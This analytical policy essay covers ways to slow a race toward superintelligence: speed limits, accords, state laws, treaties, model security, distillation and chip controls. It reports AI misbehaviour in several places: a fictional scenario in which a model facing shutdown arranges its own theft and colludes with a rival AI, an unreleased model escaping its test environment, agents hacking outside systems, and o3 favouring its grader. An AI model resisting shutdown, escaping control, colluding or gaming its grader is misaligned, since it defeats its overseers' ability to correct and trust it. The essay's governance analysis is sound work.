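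Someone could seize power even if alignment fully succeeds. Larsen and his co-authors expect that if a company aligned a superintelligence, a tiny group or even one person would control the only such system for some months. Kokotajlo points out that a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, which would be hard to do with nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among today's largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That would be a serious loss, but much less severe than permanent rule over everyone.

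The gradual loss of human influence gives people the most time to react. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition could push companies to automate their work until society depends on AI, without any single step looking like a disaster. Companies that would prefer to keep people in charge may still hand decisions to AI if a rival gains by doing so. Slowing the final stage of AGI development would not necessarily prevent this, because weaker systems could also take over many jobs.

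Conflict among AI systems could make theft dangerous in a less obvious way. In the AI Futures Project's scenario with several companies, a misaligned American model expects its developer to shut it down. It helps run the company's security and uses that position to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy then secretly makes a deal with China's leading AI, which is also misaligned. The American government later has two AIs test each other for misalignment, but the results are too ambiguous for human experts to settle. The scenario is fiction, but it shows that a security plan can fail if a misaligned model is part of the security team.

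War between great powers and nuclear war have a longer record than misaligned AI. In October 1962, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that the captain and the political officer agreed to fire it, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, who happened to be on board, persuaded the captain to wait for orders. Automated weapons could leave no time for such a decision. Still, governments have kept control of their nuclear weapons for 80 years, and Kokotajlo thinks developers' ability to control advanced AI is vastly worse. A nuclear arsenal mainly threatens other countries, but a misaligned AI also threatens its owner, which should give even a ruthless government a reason to be careful.

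The risk from a rushed or stolen AI compares worst with other risks in how little warning it would give and how hard it would be to reverse. Nuclear war could kill an enormous number of people, but it would probably leave survivors who could govern themselves, whereas an AI that took lasting control would end human self-government. Comparisons of likelihood are much weaker, because the estimates for AI vary so widely and rest on no past cases.

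### Remedies that make another danger worse

A government could reduce the number of racing companies by merging them into a single national project. That would also make it easier to keep AI away from terrorists, but it would put great power in one place and could frighten rival countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates four broad strategies on the harms its authors most want to avoid:

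| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting authoritarian rule or other lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt on frontier development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

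These ratings are MIRI's judgments, and MIRI favours a halt, the option it rates best. It acknowledges that a halt would be difficult to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI. Someone who thinks alignment is easy would rate the risk of losing control under the national project much lower, but would still have to consider the project's effects on war and the concentration of power.

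## Agreements and laws that could slow a race

MIRI favours an international halt, but developers and governments would have to agree to one and keep to it. Short of a halt, a company can slow down alone, several compancan accept a shared limit, or a government can impose one by law. Wider arrangements restrain more competitors but take longer to negotiate, and there may be little time if AI can replace top researchers in 2027.

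The kind of limit also affects which developers lose most. A limit on the speed of development lets every developer keep improving slowly, so a company that is ahead stays ahead. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. Leaders therefore lose more from a ceiling than from a speed limit, and the reverse is true for followers.

### One company

In 2026 at least two leading companies slowed down without waiting for their rivals. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In November Anthropic's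 chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a training delay at his company (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Outsiders usually have to take a company's word that it follows its safety practices. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company follows those practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.

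The evaluators would also monitor how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has begun to publish these three figures, which its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes. The division of computing power is especially useful for a speed limit, because Gan's common rule caps the share that goes to capability research. An evaluator who could see that share could tell whether the company had kept to the cap. The public might still learn little, since Anthropic redacted much of what METR found most informative in its October assessment.

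The main weakness of one lab slowing down by itself is that its rivals carry on. In Gan's model, if one of three labs cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 10%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. The same limit on all three would lower it to 52%.

Amodei thinks a careful company can change its rivals by example, which he calls a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always took more interest in that practice. This is one executive's account of his own company. The effect is also more plausible for a practice that is easy to adopt than for a six-month delay, which a rival could use to take the lead. Amodei concedes that the method works best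 for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took part. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company is supposed to set up:

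1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

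The accord covers alignment work directly, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. It creates no new legal duties and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

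An auditor could notice a breach and tell the board, but the accord does not require companies to publish auditors' findings. The board must also be willing to act. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better controls would not have helped much if managers had ignored them too.

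Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits could lower the risk by improving safety work, but the labs would use part of the improvement to go faster. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and the labs kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. In the model, however, the labs raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. They would respond the same way if the four layers were compulsory.

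Gan's model leaves out the possibility that an auditor finds a serious fault and the board stops the project until staff fix it. In that case, the accord would slow the company down. The accord is too new for anyone to know whether boards will do this, which depends on how independent they are and how much a delay would cost.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Such meetings could lead to a shared limit on speed, but competition law is an obstacle because an agreement among rivals to hold back better products can look like a cartel. Gan notes that the US Justice Department judges qualifying joint work on standards by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks regulators could treat a limit on research differently from an agreement on prices. Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need the government's support.

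### A ceiling based on how well models predict text

Two months later, OpenAI's leaders went beyond the accord. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that AI companies should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

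They suggested perplexity as a common measure, following a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text by assigning a probability to each option. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/4, its loss is ln 4, about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the ceiling on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

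One advantage of this measure is that loss has kept falling as models improved, even as many benchmarks became too easy to be useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that loss can also forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the article on 4 December in reply to Pachocki and included Anthropic's own figures. The drawback of publishing such figures is that they give competitors a clearer picture of where a company stands, as Pachocki wrote in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

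Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning. The scores below come from a composite measure of capability in Kaplan's article, as reported by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and by Lorica in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
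| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also warns that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could increase the risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The o3 experiments also support this concern, since the model sided with its grader more as reinforcement learning continued.

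In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that the capabilities of open models at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast as those of the open frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same ratio held for the leading companies, progress that now takes a year would take about 1.9 years under a perplexity limit, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, because companies that could no longer improve pre-training might put far more effort into everything else.

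Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit prevented them from using those methods in a frontier model. The unused discoveries would build up into what is called an overhang. A thief who ignored the limit could steal these discoveries and use them at once. Capabilities could also jump if the limit ended or a company broke it.

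The three authors, who work at the AI Futures Project, still support the proposal. An overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained before it. They would also like the rule to restrict research on better pre-training methods, and a competent third party to judge compliance. An auditor could test every company's model on the same texts and read its training code for tricks. A crude trick would be easy to spot. For example, a model that gives the letter Z zero probability has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, however capable the model is. A change in how the model splits up words could be much harder to classify as cheating.

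Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures track the danger more closely, but they are harder to reduce to one number that companies cannot dispute. Larsen and his co-authors think post-training alone might already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, so a limit without such measures could fail to prevent the outcome that matters most.

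### National law

A law can bind a company that would not have signed a pledge. On 2 June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare calls the result a de facto licensing system.

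This system has force, but it acts too late to stop a race, because a company can train a stronger model and use it for its own research while the government examines the previous one. Thirty days before release is also a short time for alignment work, unless the government uses the findings to demand more.

Outsiders also cannot judge how well the system works. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the confidential framework. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. A company that does not know the rules cannot plan its safety work around them, and no one could show it if the government treated one company more harshly than another.

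Three states have passed public rules. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. None of them limits the speed of development, but they touch safety and security in several ways:

- SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that the company uses only internally. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.
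- The RAISE Act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million.
- SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The rule on internal models matters because a company in a race may put its most dangerous system to work on research before customers see it. The main weakness is that a developer largely writes its own framework, so it can comply while promising little. The penalties are also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the RAISE Act covers, which is probably less than a month's lead is worth. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the Illinois audits will start after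 the most dangerous period has begun.

State laws could also give way to federal policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order meant to protect AI companies from inconsistent and costly state rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that a federal law should replace some state rules, but only in the specific safety areas the law covers. Anthropic wants such a law to add requirements for regular reports on a developer's overall risk and for at least one qualified independent evaluator.

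In November Amodei outlined a federal law that would go further. It would require companies to assess their risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators lasting access. It would also govern the overall pace of frontier development and set "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process by which AI builds better AI, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project proposes starting with a simpler temporary ban on improving frontier models, including unreleased ones. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models. Inspectors could check this more easily than they could judge a safety argument.

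Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to his September essay, but their responses don't commit anyone to a law. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are causing a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under a plan from the head of the company that is currently winning. A speed limit that kept every company in its present place would suit Anthropic, which is a good reason to have someone else set the limit rather than to have no limit.

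### What rival countries could agree

A national law does not bind other countries, and even a short pause could end American companies' lead over China. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, a seven-month American pause would let them catch up, assuming they kept their pace and did not depend on copying American models. A longer slowdown therefore needs China's agreement or some other way to hold Chinese developers back.

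*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2024 paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the United States and China have more reason to agree than they may think. The beliefs that motivate a race also imply that it is likely to destroy what the winner wanted to protect. If the United States races because it expects superintelligence to bring overwhelming military power, China can reason the same way. It would then see an American victory as a threat to its survival and might start a war to prevent it. A system powerful enough to defeat China would also be very hard to control, especially if its developers had hurried. If they did control it, whoever commanded it could become too powerful for American democracy to restrain.

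On this view, the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each most wants both to hold back but does not want to hold back alone. The table gives invented payoffs for one country.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 2 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 6p + 2(1 − p), or 4p + 2. Holding back is better when p is greater than one third. If the country instead believes that winning alone would be worth 12 rather than 6, racing is worth 10p + 2, so racing is better whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance about the rival's intentions no longer helps.

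The argument therefore persuades only governments that already believe winning would be dangerous for the winner. A president who thinks that alignment is easy and that his own country would use superintelligence well will put the value of winning closer to 12. Katzke and Futerman's argument can persuade a president who distrusts China, but only if he doubts that he could control the superintelligence his country built.

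The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* sets out a programme for this kind of cooperation, in which the United States and China slow the approach to superintelligence together and can keep an international pause in place until alignment is solved. That condition fits the goal better than a fixed number of months, because nobody knows how long the work will take. But a government that wanted to resume development could declare the problem solved, and experts who disagree about whether today's models are aligned would probably also disagree about whether it was right.

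The two governments are far from such an agreement. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage more cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in his second essay. A hotline would not limit AI development, but it could prevent a dangerous mistake. If American AI agents escaped a test and attacked Chinese servers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick call might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But in the same month, American agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, and China threatened countermeasures. Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, though a company's chief executive cannot commit a government to them.

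### What inspectors could detect

Two governments that distrust each other need a limit that each can check. The amount of computation in a training run is a natural choice, because it depends on chips, which inspectors can count. SB 53 already uses a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations to define a frontier model. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above that size, and suppose each chip does 10¹⁵ calculations a second, works at 40% of its full speed and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. A secret project would then need the following:

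| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ calculations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |

The largest of these projects would use more electricity than 100,000 American homes and would be hard to hide from satellites, power companies and spies. The smallest could fit in an ordinary building, but it would take so long that its model would be of little use in a race. Inspectors would mainly have to look for medium-sized projects, which would be easier to find if the treaty required each country to register its chips.

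Better training methods would gradually weaken such a limit. If researchers learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, 10,000 chips could produce it in 29 days without reaching the threshold. The treaty would have to lower the limit over time or restrict the research. Research is much harder to monitor, because a new method can begin with a few people and a small experiment.

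Inspectors would also have to know what legal data centres were doing. A company can move chips from serving customers to capability research without changing how the building looks from outside. Evaluators inside the company could check the records, but China might not let Americans do this in its laboratories, and the United States is just as likely to refuse Chinese evaluators. Monitoring equipment on the chips might be more acceptable if both countries could trust that nobody had tampered with it and that it did not leak secrets.

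Use of a stolen model would be even harder to detect. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a thief could run the stolen model without approaching a limit on training. An agreement that left companies' security weak could therefore slow the honest participants while a thief used their best models.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that inspections can be imperfect as long as each side notices a breach soon enough to respond. But Gan points out that even if everyone complies today, each side would still improve its chance of winning by making secret progress. The inspections would therefore have to last as long as the limit.

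### The case against slowing down

Many people who take the dangers seriously still oppose a pause. Amodei calls one "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they could not. But he does want the leading companies to slow down. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for alignment work. He also argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

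The worry about handing the lead to a less careful rival is reasonable when a limit binds only one side, but weaker when an agreement binds both and inspectors can check compliance. People who raise this worry also assume that their own side is the careful one, and as Tan's model shows, two rivals can both believe this.

Controls can also concentrate power. A government that can hold back any model can favour companies that please it, and this favouritism is hard to expose if the framework is secret. An international body with the sole right to build superintelligence would be an even greater prize for anyone seeking power. Public rules and independent courts reduce this danger within a democracy, but nothing equivalent exists between countries. A treaty that stops everyone is therefore safer in this respect than one that lets a single project continue.

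Delaying advanced AI would also cause deaths that the AI could have prevented. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If medicine developed with advanced AI would prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths. But if the same delay lowered the chance of an AI killing all 8 billion people by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. On these invented figures, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points. If the year produced no useful alignment work, the 6 million people would die without any reduction in the risk.

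People could still benefit from existing models if development slowed. A cap on capability research would leave more computing power for customers, including medical researchers. Society would lose the discoveries that require a stronger model, and nobody knows how many there are.

Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race would leave rival states less time to misjudge one another and go to war. Miles Brundage warns that rivalry makes companies neglect safety and security, which is a reason to slow the race. Both dangers could be real, so whether to slow it depends on which is greater.

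Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from 40% to 30%, but there is a chance w that countries start a catastrophic war during that year. The total risk after waiting is then w + (1 − w) × 30%, which is below 40% only if w is less than about 14%. If the delay would lower the AI risk only from 4% to 3%, a war risk of about 1% cancels the benefit. Someone who expects a large gain from more alignment work therefore has good reason to side with Brundage, while Kreps's position makes more sense to someone who thinks alignment is nearly solved.

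The calculation favors Kreps's argument because it assumes that the danger of war ends when AGI arrives. A country that saw its rival about to win could attack at that moment, and a faster race would bring that moment sooner and give diplomats less time. Her argument is most convincing against a slowdown in which each side hides its work. If inspectors could tell each country roughly how far the other had got, a slower approach to AGI would involve less of the uncertainty she fears.

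## Preventing theft, and deterring rivals

A developer that keeps to an agreed speed limit cannot speed up when a thief catches up, so slowing down makes protection against theft more important. Companies can secure their model weights and make their models' outputs harder to copy. Governments can restrict the chips a thief would need, or threaten to sabotage a rival's project. Any of these measures could give a careful developer more time for alignment work, but some could also make a race worse.

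### What the highest security level would require

SL5, the top level on RAND's scale, aims to stop the most capable states even when stealing a model is one of their top priorities. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first drafted in March 2026, compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. To withstand it, a company would have to do at least the following:

- Cut the network on which it trains and uses its best models off from the internet.
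- Keep the weights in a smaller isolated area, where only code that the company has tested and signed can run.
- Make the connection out of that area physically too slow to carry the weights away.
- Let staff near the protected hardware only in pairs, and repeat their background checks every 13 months.
- Shield rooms and equipment so that nobody outside can pick up radio signals from the chips.

The slow connection would protect weights even if the other defences failed. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, suggests a limit of about one megabyte a second on all data leaving a research data centre. At that rate, a 5-terabyte model would take 58 days to steal, even if the thief used the whole connection. The limit would do much less to protect secret training methods, which take up far less space.

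Companies cannot yet buy everything on the list, because today's AI chips lack some of the protections in the standard and chipmakers need years to add them. The task force that wrote the standard wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *AI Security Priorities*. They estimate that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but that SL5 would take at least five years and need help from national security agencies. Even the task force's date is too late if AI can replace top researchers in 2027.

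It is also uncertain whether SL5 would be enough. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a personal essay by an employee of Apollo Research, notes that some experts RAND consulted thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The essay argues that lower levels are still worth having because they reduce the number of groups that can steal a model, and a state that steals one would at least try to keep it from terrorists.

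### Who would pay

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. He proposes that the US government own them and run them with companies, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He argues that companies will not do enough alone because they would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and because a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. A RAND review found that overseers of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries had imposed common security standards for a similar reason, believing that market forces alone were too weak.

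Gekker and colleagues say that SL5 also needs counterintelligence work and secure sites that companies cannot provide themselves, so money is not the only reason to involve the government. A company can check a job applicant's criminal record, but it has no power to investigate whether a foreign intelligence service is blackmailing that person. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations. However, the SL5 standard also leaves open whether private background checks can be good enough, so the case for government help does not depend on their word.

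If every company had to have the same security, no company would be at a disadvantage from paying for it alone. But security also makes a lead easier to keep, so companies would still have an added incentive to race. A government that pays for the buildings could offset this by requiring the companies that use them to do a minimum amount of alignment work.

### The cost to research and outside scrutiny

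Strict security slows researchers down. They wait for permission to run experiments, discuss their ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that safety research may suffer most, because much of it consists of experimenting on the most capable model, and tight security rules out wide access to that model. Researchers who study a model's internal activity would have particular trouble, since the data they export might reveal something about the weights. The essay still calls this a small drawback compared with the benefit of protecting a technology that could cause extreme harm.

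Capability research could slow down too, but only at companies that adopt the SL5 standard. The standard keeps each isolated area at a single site and requires companies to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. It acknowledges that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

How much outside scrutiny is lost depends on what a company keeps secret. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would protect the weights but publish nearly all research, and anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres to experiment on the newest models. Outside experts could then look for mistakes in a company's argument that its model is safe. A company would also gain less from a dangerous new method if its rivals could see it immediately. For example, many researchers value being able to read a model's written reasoning, but each company has a reason to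 explore designs that would prevent this, in case a competitor does so first.

The drawback is that secret projects could read the research as well. The plan gives very rough estimates of how much progress in training methods would leak to them:

| Policy | Share that leaks |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly all research | 67% |
| Keep research on secure sites and release edited reports | 47% |
| Also stop researchers from leaving the sites or sending out information | 14% |

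The plan favours publication on the grounds that badly designed regulation is more dangerous than secret projects. But it assumes that the United States and China have already agreed to limit development and can check each other's data centres. Without such a deal, publishing everything would help a rival that is still racing, so a better compromise for now is to give vetted outside evaluators access inside the company, as Anthropic has promised to do.

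### Limits on copying outputs

A company can make distillation harder by checking who its customers are and watching how they use its models. But honest customers also ask many questions about programming, so a detector can mistake them for copiers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to a distillation campaign, about the number in the Alibaba case. A detector catches 90% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 22,500 copiers and 99,750 honest customers, so about 82% of the flagged accounts would be innocent.

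Closing all of those accounts would lose customers, and asking for identity documents would reduce the privacy of some of them. A company can do better by looking for groups of accounts that share payment details or send related questions. Sharing its findings with other companies could help further, because a campaign that divides its questions among Claude, GPT and Gemini looks small to each developer. The House Homeland Security Committee's recommendations in November included sharing threat information. Governments also have to separate misuse from ordinary work. According to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the American agencies recognise in their advisory that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique.

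Developers can also make their models' answers less useful for training. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a feature in October 2026 that stops customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. Such features can also affect honest users, including safety researchers outside the company, who sometimes edit conversations to see how a model would behave in an invented situation.

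None of this stops a copier from buying other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to prevent than direct attacks. The House committee also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

Sanctions would target the company that benefits, however it got the data. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, supports a House bill against model theft, H.R. 8283, and wants the government to put the Chinese developers involved on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations. Zhou reports that, as of October, the government had not listed them for distillation. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan the government announced in the spring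 would worry Chinese developers. A listing may also have little effect on a company that already cannot buy the best American chips, and China has threatened countermeasures.

Hansen argues that such measures would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. They could, but only if American companies use the time for safety. These companies' closest competitors are usually one another, and stopping Chinese distillation would not slow competition among them. It would mainly widen America's lead over China. A wider lead could help if the two governments later negotiate a slowdown, or it could make China more anxious to catch up.

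### Chip controls

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them. If each chip has 0.2 terabytes of memory, it takes 25 chips just to store a 5-terabyte model. Ten thousand chips could then hold 400 copies, and each copy could work on several tasks at once. Together, the copies would be equivalent to a large team of AI researchers, but the same chips would need more than nine months for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. A shortage of chips therefore hinders a thief more in building a successor than in using the stolen model.

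The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company could get around this by renting chips in another country, and a new rule aims to close that route, according to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main terms:

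- Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation.
- Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
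- Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

A chip that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second with 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 such chips. At 40% of full speed, they would take more than ten years to do a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, but they could hold 30 copies of a 5-terabyte model. The limit would therefore prevent a company from training a frontier model at one data centre, but not from running a stolen one. A company might also rent fewer chips at each of several separate data centres, although the rule counts linked data centres together.

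The same rule removed the export category for model weights, which the government had said in 2025 it would not enforce. The rule therefore controls the chips a thief needs but not the weights themselves. Removing the category changes little for theft, because someone stealing weights would not have applied for an export licence.

It is hard to tell how much chip controls slow Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November article in The Business Times, cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. If research speed depends on computing power in the way Gan assumes, a developer would have to lose three quarters of its computing power to slow down that much. The estimate is plausible for a company that relies on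 rented chips, but Moonshot has a reason to exaggerate the harm while the government is still accepting comments on the rule.

The longer record is mixed. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and chip controls have been in force throughout. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Meituan trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, which suggests that the controls will matter less as China's chip industry improves. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from a larger gap, has asked for tighter controls, arguing that Chinese rivals are closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

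The main objection is that chip controls deepen the rivalry that makes a race dangerous. Chen and Li report that China's Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, safety equals lead divided by enmity, so controls help only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. For example, if controls raise the lead from 0.4 to 0.6 but double enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

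Chip controls may also make the weaker side less careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when there are few competitors, those with fewer resources may spend less on safety. But a government that knows where advanced chips are can enforce a treaty more easily, and it can offer to relax its controls in exchange for inspections.

### The threat of sabotage

A government could also try to discourage theft by threatening to retaliate. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI as the most important proposal. Such a strategy is difficult because the government would have to prove who was responsible, and because a public warning about certain models would show spies which ones are most valuable.

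Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more ambitious form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tries to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, because they would be at that state's mercy if it succeeded and in danger if it lost control of its AI. Sabotage could begin with hidden cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to attacks on power supplies or the data centre itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat of sabotage to discourage states from seeking such dominance.

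Several things would have to be true for the threat to work:

- Each state can tell when a rival is getting close.
- It can damage the project in time, and the rival cannot quickly repair the damage.
- Each state believes that its rival will attack if it races and will not attack if it holds back.
- An attack does not start a wider war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests ways to make these conditions more likely, such as inspections, agreed rules about which projects are acceptable, and data centres built far from cities.

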